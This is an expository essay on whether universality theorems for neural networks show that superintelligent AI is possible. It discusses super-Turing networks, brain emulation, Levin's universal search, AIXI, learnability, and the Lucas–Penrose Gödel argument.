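How much a network can still compute depends on the kind of noise. Maass and Orponen showed that if the noise stays below a small enough limit, a suitable network can simulate any given finite automaton without error. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and Maass and Sontag (1998) proved that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. The network would have to retain the first symbol until the string ends, and at every step there is some chance of losing it.

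These limits apply to a network with a fixed number of units. Chung and Siegelmann restored Turing completeness by letting the memory grow. Their network has 54 units of fixed precision and two stacks of additional units. It stores the tape symbols nearest the Turing machine's head among the 54 units. When one of those storage units is full, the network pushes its contents onto a stack as a block, and when one is empty, the network pops a block back into it. The number of additional units grows in proportion to the tape, but most of them are idle, so the running time stays proportional to that of the Turing machine. Chung and Siegelmann note that the Neural Turing Machine, a trainable network with a memory bank of fixed size, is not Turing-complete at bounded precision because its memory cannot grow.

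### Why real weights seem to beat Turing machines

A network with arbitrary real weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can. One is the halting problem described earlier, whose answer aₙ for the nth Turing machine is 1 if the machine halts and 0 if not. The number

r = (2a₁ + 1)/4 + (2a₂ + 1)/4² + (2a₃ + 1)/4³ + …

is an infinitely deep stack. A network that has r as one of its weights can copy it into a unit, pop it n − 1 times and read the top bit, which is the answer for machine n.

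The same method works for any yes-or-no function of strings if we list all the strings in order and store the answers. A string of length n may be about 2ⁿ places down the list, so the network may need exponential time to reach its answer. For polynomial-time computation, *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) uses a more compact code based on circuits. A circuit is a fixed wiring of simple logic gates that handles inputs of one length. The digits of a single weight store one circuit for each length, and a network of about 1,000 units finds the right circuit and runs it.

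In polynomial time, these networks can compute exactly the functions in P/poly, which are those with circuits of polynomial size. The circuits for different input lengths need not come from a single algorithm, so the class includes some non-computable functions. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, describes the same class in terms of a Turing machine helped by an all-knowing adviser, who may give polynomially many bits of advice but must give the same advice for all inputs of the same length. Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely, however, that such networks could solve the hard search problems known as NP-hard in polynomial time.

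The extra power comes entirely from the information in the weight. A weight such as √2 has infinitely many digits, but a Turing machine can calculate them as it needs them. Computable irrational weights therefore add no computational power, a point that Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2006) credit to the logician Martin Davis in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*. Siegelmann, with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà, also found an infinite hierarchy between the two extremes, in which weights that contain more information allow a network to compute more. The network with weight r only looks up answers to the halting problem, and whoever set the weight would have needed to know those answers already.

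Siegelmann defends real weights by analogy with physics, arguing that planets move according to the exact value of the gravitational constant whether or not anyone can measure it. But an exact weight is not necessarily useful. Almost every real number is non-computable, so a randomly chosen weight would let a network output a non-computable sequence of digits, though the sequence would be useless for answering any question someone wanted to ask.

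Siegelmann also points out that the network never needs infinite precision at any one time. She and Sontag proved that the first T steps depend only on a number of digits of each weight proportional to T. This makes the model less fragile, but it also means that a rational weight with enough digits gives the same results for those T steps, so no finite set of tests could show that a network was super-Turing. Storing the answers for just the first 100 Turing machines would require a physical weight accurate to about one part in 10⁶⁰. Siegelmann accepts that continuous noise can reduce these networks to finite automata or something weaker.

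She also proposes that a network could learn further digits of its weights while it computes. If a computable training process produces the digits from computable data, a Turing machine can produce them too. If they come from some non-computable process in nature, a Turing machine that received the same data could use them just as well.

### One network for every function

The approximation theorem may require a new network for each function and tolerance. A universal recurrent network stays the same for every computable function, but its input has to be a string of symbols or a number in the special stack code. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025) combines the two kinds of universality by constructing a single recurrent ReLU network that receives an ordinary number x between 0 and 1, a code for a function f and a tolerance ε. After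 enough repetitions, its output is within ε of f(x). Layers of 12 units are enough when f has one input.

A function whose graph consists of straight pieces with rational coefficients, such as the five-piece approximation of x² from the previous section, has a finite description as its code. Any other continuous function is the limit of a sequence of such functions, so its code lists their descriptions one after another as the digits of a single real number. Some procedure generates those digits if f is computable. The theorem also holds when f is not computable, but the code then contains, as the weight r does, infinite information that no procedure can supply.

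The hard part of the construction is converting x into the stack code. The first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can't reproduce a jump. Bournez and colleagues therefore convert two numbers, x and a slightly shifted copy, chosen so that at least one is safely away from any jump. A failed conversion produces a positive error signal. The network keeps doubling this signal and subtracts it from that conversion's result, which eventually falls below zero. The larger result is then the correct one.

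The network is also efficient, in that it needs only a polynomial number of repetitions if a Turing machine can approximate f in polynomial time. The proof establishes this bound for values of x with finitely many binary digits. For other values, as Bournez and colleagues acknowledge, the error signal can start so small that there is no limit on how long the doubling takes. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of their theorem, under which one number of repetitions is enough for all x.

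All the information about f is in the code, and none is in the network's weights. If superintelligent behaviour is computable, some code would make this network produce it, just as some program would make an ordinary computer produce it. The theorem doesn't give the length of that code or a way to find it.

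## The case that universality leaves no barrier in principle

Frost and Miotti's film presents the affirmative view in its most popular form. Early on, the narrator defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do whatever a human can do on a computer. Some viewers will expect AI to stall before then, and the narrator replies that people have wrongly predicted such limits for years, from chess to open-ended conversation. The narrator then turns to principles of computation and what a "sufficiently large AI model" should be able to do.

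In the film, universality supports only the claim that AI can reach human level. The step to superintelligence depends on the separate claim that AI systems that can do any human's computer work can also design better AI systems, run as millions of copies and work faster than people. The line also begins "The way we train AIs", although neither family of theorems covers training. A more careful version of the argument claims only that a suitable network exists.

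### The argument in premises

1. A system's intelligence depends only on a function from everything it has taken in so far to what it does next.
2. Some function of this kind greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many domains.
3. At least one such function is computable.
4. For every computable function, some neural network computes it.

Therefore, some neural network is superintelligent. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

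Premise 4 is Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem about recurrent networks, with its assumptions of unlimited time and precision. The universal approximation theorem supports a version of premise 4 for prompts up to a fixed length. In that version, premise 3 holds automatically, because the function is a finite table and every finite table is computable. For inputs of unlimited length, premise 3 needs support that neither theorem gives. Neither theorem bears on premises 1 and 2.

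Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if we measure intelligence by performance, as Bostrom does. People don't always respond to the same situation in the same way, but the function can output probabilities instead of a single action.

Premise 2 is that there is room above the human level. Chess has plenty, but tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful person never loses and no system can do better than that. For mathematics, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that proved finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. Human experts had worked on both problems for many years. The premise also requires room in very many other domains, where the evidence is less direct.

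Some people would skip premises 2 and 3. *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* describes the view that Turing completeness could itself mark maximal intelligence, because it measures the breadth of tasks a system can carry out. By that standard, a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be maximally intelligent. It could run a superintelligent program if one exists, but the claim that one exists comes from premises 2 and 3.

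The usual defence of premise 3 is that nobody has refuted it. *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. No such proof is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, so there is no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This argument puts the burden of proof on the sceptics but gives no positive reason to believe the premise, though physics may provide one.

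### Simulating a brain

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch recast the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about nature. He proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system, which includes any object on which people can experiment. A simulation is perfect if, under some program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the system. The proposal is now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

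A Turing machine does not meet this standard for classical systems, because their states vary continuously. The machine's possible inputs form a list, and no list can include every point of a continuum. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer does meet the standard, as far as we know from current physics. A Turing machine can still compute every function of whole numbers that the quantum computer can.

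For the argument about intelligence, an approximate simulation is enough. Brains keep working despite constant random disturbance from heat and chemistry. If a simulation's errors are smaller than those disturbances, it behaves as the simulated person might well have behaved. Maass and Orponen's limits on noisy analog systems also support this view.

The argument is that a brain is a physical system, some program can simulate it as closely as necessary, and a universal network can run that program, so some network behaves like a given human being. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch concluded that AGI "must be possible", given enough time and memory. He also wrote that six decades of research had made no progress towards it, and that the missing piece was a philosophical idea about how minds create explanations. He wrote this long before today's language models,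 but it shows that he considered the proof of possibility little evidence that AGI was close.

Deutsch regards his principle as empirical. A physical device that computes the halting function is logically possible, and if experiments confirmed a theory that allowed one, a brain might be such a device. The brain argument is therefore as secure as the physics behind it, which is well supported but not mathematically proven.

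Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the best-known philosophical version:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By "AI", he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that such a system will exist unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. This conclusion is stronger than the universality argument needs, because it predicts what people will be able to build.

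The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any computer could match the human mind. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a computer. If the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could perhaps build machines that use the same processes. This may answer the objection to artificial intelligence in general, but it doesn't answer the objection to premise 3, because such a machine would do something that no ordinary neural network can.

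### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers acknowledges that brain emulation alone does not clearly lead to greater-than-human intelligence, since beyond a certain point better emulation only gives a more faithful copy of a human brain. He suggests that people might go further by running emulated brains on faster hardware, linking them in large clusters or modifying them.

An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain gets through a forty-year career in about two weeks, but it computes the same function, because it gives the same replies to the same inputs. The function changes if the emulation uses the extra speed to think for longer before it answers. Suppose a program simulates a thousand of the best living researchers, gives them a library and computers, and lets them work together for a century of simulated time on each question. The function from questions to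 their final answers is computable if the behaviour of a single brain is. It would very probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence for any question that thought and existing evidence can settle, though not for questions that need new experiments.

This is the best support for premises 2 and 3 together, because it assumes no kind of intelligence that humans lack. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by describing superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans. The simulated institute could meet that bar too, since no real organization can spend a century on every question.

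Chalmers doubts that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be. He doesn't find it very plausible that we are already "at a limit point in intelligence space", or at a local peak with no easy route to anything higher. He also thinks it unlikely that human processing is even close to what physics allows.

Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that improvement slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Chalmers's counterexample, a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point. Such diminishing returns would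 stop Good's explosion, but they would not affect the simulated institute, which needs only more computation.

### Levin's universal search

A third argument for the affirmative view, which does not depend on brains, is that a network able to run any program can run one that searches for solutions to whatever problem it receives. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, suggest that a transformer could simulate the universal search algorithm that Leonid Levin published in 1973. They conclude that a single transformer of fixed size could "in principle" perform a form of general reasoning. Their theorem lets the context window grow with the problem, whereas Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, find that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length.

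Levin's algorithm handles problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number or a proof of a theorem. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the idea with two candidate methods. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone.

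Universal search does the same with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the time, and a program of l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time:

1. Set the budget t to 2 steps.
2. Take each program of up to log₂ t bits in turn, shortest first, and run it for t/2ˡ steps, where l is its length.
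3. If a program produces an answer within its allowance and the answer passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise, double t and return to step 2.

The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The shares therefore add up to at most 1, so a round with budget t takes at most t steps.

Suppose the best program for a problem is 3 bits long and needs 5 steps, including the check. It receives an eighth of each budget. With a budget of 32 it gets only 4 steps, but with a budget of 64 it gets 8 and succeeds. The rounds up to and including that one take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, about 25 times as many as the program itself needs.

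In general, if the best program has L bits and needs T steps, the search takes fewer than 2ᴸ⁺² × T steps. Chedid gives 2ᴸ⁺¹ × T, which assumes that some round's allowance is exactly T. In the example, that bound would be 80 steps, but the search can take longer. The extra factor of two doesn't affect the argument.

The factor depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. If a 1,000-bit program factors numbers quickly, universal search takes the same multiple of that program's running time for ten-digit numbers as for ten-million-digit numbers. Li and Wang therefore say that universal search matches the fastest possible algorithm "in an asymptotic sense". We can run the search without knowing the fast program or whether one exists.

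### What the search costs

A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but for L = 1,000 the factor 2ᴸ is about 10³⁰¹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had carried out one step every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 10¹⁴¹ steps, too few by a factor of 10¹⁶⁰. A supercomputer running 10¹⁸ steps a second could finish the search within a year only for programs of about 80 bits, or ten characters, and only if the program itself ran almost instantly. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* remarks that the factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of the method.

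A program for general intelligence is likely to be much longer than 1,000 bits. Deutsch argues that the information for it must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, since humans have general intelligence and chimpanzees do not, and he takes this as a sign that the answer can't be very complicated. But the two genomes differ in roughly 35 million single letters, which at two bits a letter makes L about 70 million. Even a small fraction of those differences would make the program far too long for universal search to find in practice.

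The computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed the multiplying factor with an algorithm that searches for proofs that one program gives the same results as another within a stated time, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. By Chedid's account, the total running time is about five times the best provable time bound, plus the time needed to compute that bound and to find the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. *The New AI* concludes that an added constant is generally preferable to a multiplying one, but that either can make universal search infeasible in practice.

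Learning is a more promising way to reduce the time a solver needs. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, pointed out in the 1980s that a solver can reuse parts of earlier solutions. A program that mostly refers to those parts is much shorter than one written from scratch. Achille and Soatto (2025) make this precise in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* by proving that training data can speed up a solver by a factor of at most 2ᴵ, where I is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution.

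If the training data supply 900 of a solution's 1,000 bits, the remaining factor is 2¹⁰⁰, and the supercomputer would need about 40,000 years. If they supply 950 bits, the factor is 2⁵⁰ and the search takes about a millisecond. The feasibility of a general problem solver therefore depends almost entirely on how much it has learned, which universality does not determine. Achille and Soatto add that a system with unlimited computation can solve every checkable problem by brute force, without learning. They call such systems savants and propose success per unit of time as a better measure of intelligence.

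### AIXI, an agent for every computable world

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, which doesn't exist for much of what people expect from a superintelligence, such as running a company. AIXI, the agent described in Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), covers these cases. It receives observations and numerical rewards from an unknown environment. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far. It gives a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so simpler explanations count for more, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues treat Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of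 the scale of machine intelligence.

No Turing machine can run AIXI, so no network with rational weights can either. The 2012 article described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is. AIXI's optimality also depends on how it weights the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent may then never try anything else or discover its mistake.

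AIXI also has a computable version, which Hutter proved superior to any other agent with a given limit on running time, t, and on program length, l. A network could run this version, but it needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action. If the other agents' programs are limited to 1,000 bits, it needs about 10³⁰¹ times as long as they do. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that an ideal agent would outperform all others within the same time limit as theirs, but that such an agent may not exist.

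### How far each argument gets

| Argument | A suitable network exists | It is of feasible size | Training can find it | Its behaviour holds beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four premises alone | yes, if a superintelligent function exists and is computable | no support | no support | no support |
| Brain simulation | yes, if physics is computable and more thinking time or more minds are enough | some evidence at human level | weak evidence from evolution | at human level, if the copy is close enough |
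| Universal search | yes, for problems with checkable answers | few units, but impossible running time | no training needed | yes, given enough time |
| Bounded AIXI | yes, relative to its rivals and its weighting of programs | few units, but impossible running time | no training needed | yes, on the same terms |

Universal search and bounded AIXI do surprisingly well on every measure except running time. A universal recurrent network can have as few as 40 units, and the search program fits on half a page, so people could set the weights and write the input by hand. Universal search also doesn't need to generalize beyond training data, because it checks every answer before giving it. It would therefore satisfy the literal claim that a network of feasible size exists. A useful version of that claim must also limit running time and memory, and universal search fails that version by hundreds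 of orders of magnitude.

Only the brain simulation argument includes any evidence about whether the required resources are feasible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence does not require an astronomically large machine. This doesn't show that a neural network can do the same work with similar resources. Simulating a brain would be far beyond any existing computer if it required tracking individual molecules, but it might not be if a fairly simple unit could stand in for each neuron.

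Evolution provides some evidence about training too. Chalmers argues that if a process without foresight produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution took billions of years across an entire planet, and may have needed much luck. It also worked by variation and selection on living things, whereas current networks learn by gradient descent on data.

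## The case that universality says little about capability

Proponents of the deflationary view accept all these theorems but deny that they are a reason to expect capable AI. One example is in the LessWrong discussion of Frost and Miotti's film, released online as Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025). The critic who raised the polynomial objection called it dishonest to show the theorem, and argued that how well a learning algorithm generalizes matters far more for general capabilities. A second commenter agreed that the argument was invalid but suspected honest confusion, saying that a surprising number of people in machine learning seem to think the theorem explains why deep learning works. The critic then withdrew the word "dishonest".

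A third commenter thought the objection was too mild. They argued that the theorem does not even explain how networks of practical size can represent real-world functions, because it needs as many units as a lookup table has entries. The producer who conceded the point said that showing the theorem was an honest mistake, but did not give the main scriptwriter's reasons for disagreeing.

### Other universal classes

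Polynomials, sums of sine waves and interpolated lookup tables (such as the zigzag that approximated x² earlier) are all universal approximators. Nobody expects a polynomial to become superintelligent, so if trained networks are capable, the reason must be something that polynomials lack. The research blog post *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* calls universal approximation "a rather boring result" that any sufficiently nice class of functions achieves.

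Suppose a system has to continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The lowest-degree polynomial through these five points gives −15 as the next value, a simple sine wave gives 1, and a table that repeats its last entry gives 0. All three fit the examples perfectly. Polynomials, sums of sine waves and lookup tables are each universal, so each class also contains functions that fit the five examples as closely as desired and continue with any other number. Universality therefore gives no reason to expect 1 rather than −15, and the prediction depends on which of the functions that fit the data the learning method selects.

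Even a network with a single unit can be universal. The same blog post describes an activation function that places every polynomial with rational coefficients one after another along the number line. For one input between 0 and 1, a single unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function, because its bias selects the stretch containing the right polynomial. No fixed number of ReLU units can do this. But the polynomials are already built into the activation, so the whole problem is finding the bias that selects the right one.

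The same reasoning applies to Turing completeness. *Architectures and Universality*, a set of lecture slides by McAllester (2017), treats C++ as a universal architecture. If a superintelligent program exists, someone could write it in C++, yet nobody regards a C++ compiler as a step towards superintelligence. McAllester also presents a theorem that a program will do well on new data of the same kind if it fits the training data and is short compared with the amount of data, but the theorem gives no way to find such a program.

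None of this refutes the four-premise argument that some network is superintelligent. If a superintelligent function exists for prompts of limited length, some polynomial also computes it, because a polynomial can pass through any finite set of points. Defenders can accept this, but then their conclusion gives no more reason to expect superintelligence from training networks than from fitting polynomials.

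### Any bounded behaviour is a finite table

For conversations of limited length, a finite table of prompts and replies is enough to show that a suitable system exists, without any theorem about networks. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses such a table, for conversations of up to 10²⁰ bits, to argue against people who think that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine or a person and tries to tell which it is. The table shows that the behaviour is computable, so any fundamental obstacle must lie in the resources a program would need. The table is equally a problem for optimists who appeal to universality, because it already establishes what they use Cybenko's and Turing's results to show.

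With the same 50,000-token vocabulary as before, the number of different 100-token prompts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A hundred tokens is about 75 words. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than roughly 10¹²² bits. Even if every reply were a single bit, the table would exceed that limit by a factor of 10³⁴⁸. A table for prompts of about 26 tokens would also exceed it.

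A network with one hidden layer can store such a table using one unit per row. With three input bits, for example, the unit

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

outputs 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven inputs, so its output weight can hold the reply to 101. McAllester uses a construction of this kind to argue that "the Cybenko theorem is irrelevant", because the number of rows typically grows exponentially with the number of input bits. Zhao likewise calls the standard construction for continuous functions "essentially a lookup table". It divides the input region into small cells and stores one value for each, so 100 inputs with ten divisions each require 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Functions with more structure may need far fewer units, but universality doesn't show which functions have it.

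A sceptic could therefore conjecture that nothing much smaller than the table would work. Aaronson formulates this as the speculation that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. He knew of no compelling evidence for it and saw little hope of a proof. Gil Kalai suggested to him a variant in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. Both conjectures are compatible with every universality theorem. Today's language models count against both, at least for ordinary conversation, because they handle prompts of thousands of tokens with perhaps 10¹³ bits of weights. That evidence comes from building and training systems, and the theorems did not predict it.

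### Shalizi's ladder

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2024), in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability*, lists eight claims that people tend to conflate. The list progresses from the existence of an exact representation to the success of gradient descent. In the table, f is the function the network is meant to compute, and expected error is the average error over all the inputs the network might receive, weighted by how often they occur.

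| Rung | Claim | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some network computes f exactly. | True of recurrent networks if f is computable, given unlimited time and precision |
| 2 | Some network comes as close to f as desired. | The universal approximation theorems, for continuous f on a closed, bounded region |
| 3 | If f is in the class, it alone has the lowest expected error. | Depends on the measure of error, and holds for squared error |
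| 4 | If f is outside the class, networks whose expected error approaches the lowest possible value also approach f. | Follows from universal approximation if the measure is squared error |
| 5 | As the data grow, the networks with the lowest error on the data approach f. | Does not follow from universality |
| 6 | Some algorithm finds networks that approach f. | Does not follow from universality |
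| 7 | Some feasible algorithm does so. | Does not follow from universality |
| 8 | Gradient descent does so. | Does not follow from universality |

The third and fourth claims are easy to answer. If the examples contain no noise, the expected squared error of a network F is the average of (F(x) − f(x))². For polynomials as well as networks, this error is zero only if F agrees with f on essentially all the inputs that occur, and small only if F is close to f on average.

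The fifth claim is harder, because a real system is trained on a finite set of examples. Universality can be a disadvantage here. The single unit with a library of polynomials can match any set of yes-or-no answers on any finite set of inputs, so a perfect match is no evidence that it will answer correctly on the next input. Statisticians usually address this by letting the class of functions grow only slowly as data accumulate.

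The last three claims concern computation. Shalizi jokes that theoretical statisticians leave finding the minimum to others. An exhaustive search through all weights of limited precision might eventually find a good network, which would satisfy the sixth claim but not the seventh. Berzal (2026) makes the same distinction in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writing that approximation theorems "provide no efficiency, training, nor generalization guarantees".

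Even the strongest of these claims would not be enough for superintelligence. The last four all assume a supply of examples of f, which people cannot provide for problems that no human has solved. If answers can be checked, as with mathematical proofs, a system can generate its own examples by trial and error. For other problems, it is less clear where the examples would come from.

Some people go further and argue that neural networks cannot reach superintelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck" but deny that this shows the right function can be learned, or even specified, for complex systems such as living things. One of their reasons is that the approximation theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas such systems have open domains that keep shifting. The stronger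 claim needs its own evidence. If universality says little about capability, that removes one argument for superintelligent networks but doesn't show that they are impossible.

### When a missing representation is the obstacle

The usual reply is that universality is necessary but not sufficient. Zhao calls it a "necessary sanity check" because it shows that networks don't fail simply for lack of a suitable function. The perceptron, a single-unit network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, did fail for that reason.

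A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and answers "true" if the total is positive and "false" if it is negative. The XOR function is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no perceptron can compute it. Write +1 for true and −1 for false. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | XOR | Condition |
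|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | false | −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 |
| +1, +1 | false | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |
| +1, −1 | true | w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 |
| −1, +1 | true | −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2b < 0, and adding the last two gives 2b > 0. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist.

Chiang's lecture notes *Perceptrons* (2024) give Novikoff's 1962 proof that training a perceptron always succeeds if suitable weights exist. The weights start at zero, and the bias is treated as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. After each mistake, the training rule adds the input to the weights if the right answer was "true" and subtracts it if the right answer was "false".

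Let R be the length of the longest input, and γ the margin by which some ideal set of weights, scaled to length 1, classifies every example correctly. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the ideal direction, so after t mistakes their length is at least tγ. Each correction also points away from the current weights or at right angles to them, so it increases their squared length by at most R². Therefore t²γ² ≤ tR², and the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes. For the AND function, which is true only when both inputs are true, R² is 3 and γ² is 1/3, so training ends after at most nine mistakes.

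For XOR, the same rule never finishes, because every setting of the weights gets at least one of the four examples wrong. Those four examples are the entire function, so more data could not help, and neither could more computing power. What the perceptron needed was a hidden layer. With two hidden units, the network

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1

outputs −1 when the inputs are equal and +1 when they differ, which is XOR.

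Researchers already knew in 1969 that networks with more layers could compute XOR, but they did not know how to train them. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* says that the pair were strongly sceptical that such networks could be trained, and that funding agencies concluded simply that perceptrons don't work. Chiang writes that the theorem helped bring about the first "AI winter", a slump in AI research in the 1970s. Like the film, people at the time inferred too much from whether a network could represent a function.

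Universality is not necessary for superintelligence either. A superintelligent system needs to compute only one suitable function, and a class that lacks most functions might still contain that one. Quadratic polynomials are not universal, for example, but −x₁x₂ computes XOR when true is coded as 1 and false as −1. Universality is useful because it guarantees that the class contains a suitable function even if nobody knows which one it is.

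The third commenter on the film suggested a more informative theorem, which *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) also emphasises. A reasonably small network can compute any function that a reasonably small circuit can. Lookup tables lack this property. A circuit needs only 99 XOR gates to decide whether 100 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a deep network needs about 200 ReLU units. A table that lists every input with the answer "yes" needs 2⁹⁹ rows, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The theorem therefore identifies a real advantage of networks over tables, but it helps the case for superintelligence only if a reasonably small circuit can produce superintelligent behaviour.

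## Arguments that computers cannot exceed human minds

The deflationary view allows for superintelligent computers, but some philosophers and scientists deny, for different reasons, that a computer could ever exceed human minds. John Lucas and Roger Penrose hold that human thought is not computable. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that nobody could ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of it. David Deutsch, whose work on simulation supports the affirmative case, expects machines to match people one day but thinks no higher kind of mind is possible.

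### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose revived it in two widely read books in 1989 and 1994. The argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof and, given unlimited time, list every theorem. Gödel numbered the sentences and proofs of such a system, F, so that claims about what F proves become claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F does not prove G.

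Suppose F proves G. Checking that proof is a routine calculation, so F can also prove that the proof exists, which amounts to the negation of G. F then proves both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

Lucas and Penrose apply this to minds roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the statements about numbers that a certain mathematician can prove. Those statements are the theorems of a formal system F.
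2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning, and so can prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the program cannot, which contradicts step 1.

If the argument works, no program matches the mathematician, and neither does any neural network that an ordinary computer can simulate.

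Most critics reject step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F covers everything the mathematician could ever prove. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician equivalent to F could therefore prove the conditional but not G, and nobody has shown that real mathematicians can do better.

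Mathematicians have also been wrong about whether their axioms were consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had derived arithmetic.

Penrose answers that he means only reasoning that mathematicians regard, on reflection, as beyond doubt. But a program that reproduced such reasoning might be as hard to read as a brain, and then nobody could tell by reading it that it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if a person is a machine, they cannot know which one. Penrose later tried to avoid this problem by deriving a contradiction from the assumption "I am F". Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own reasoning is sound, and that it arises whether or not we are computers.

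There are also truths that a particular person cannot consistently assert. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see and say that it is true, but this hardly shows that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

Turing considered the same argument a decade before Lucas, in his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He granted that any proof-checking machine fails to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But mathematicians, unlike such machines, make mistakes, and he thought this was an "unavoidable corollary" of their ability to find entirely new methods. He therefore proposed machines that learn from experience and are sometimes wrong. Their assertions need not form a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not limit them in the way the argument requires. Turing added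 that a machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every truth and still be worthless, so the proper test is how often a machine is right. He expected learning machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long.

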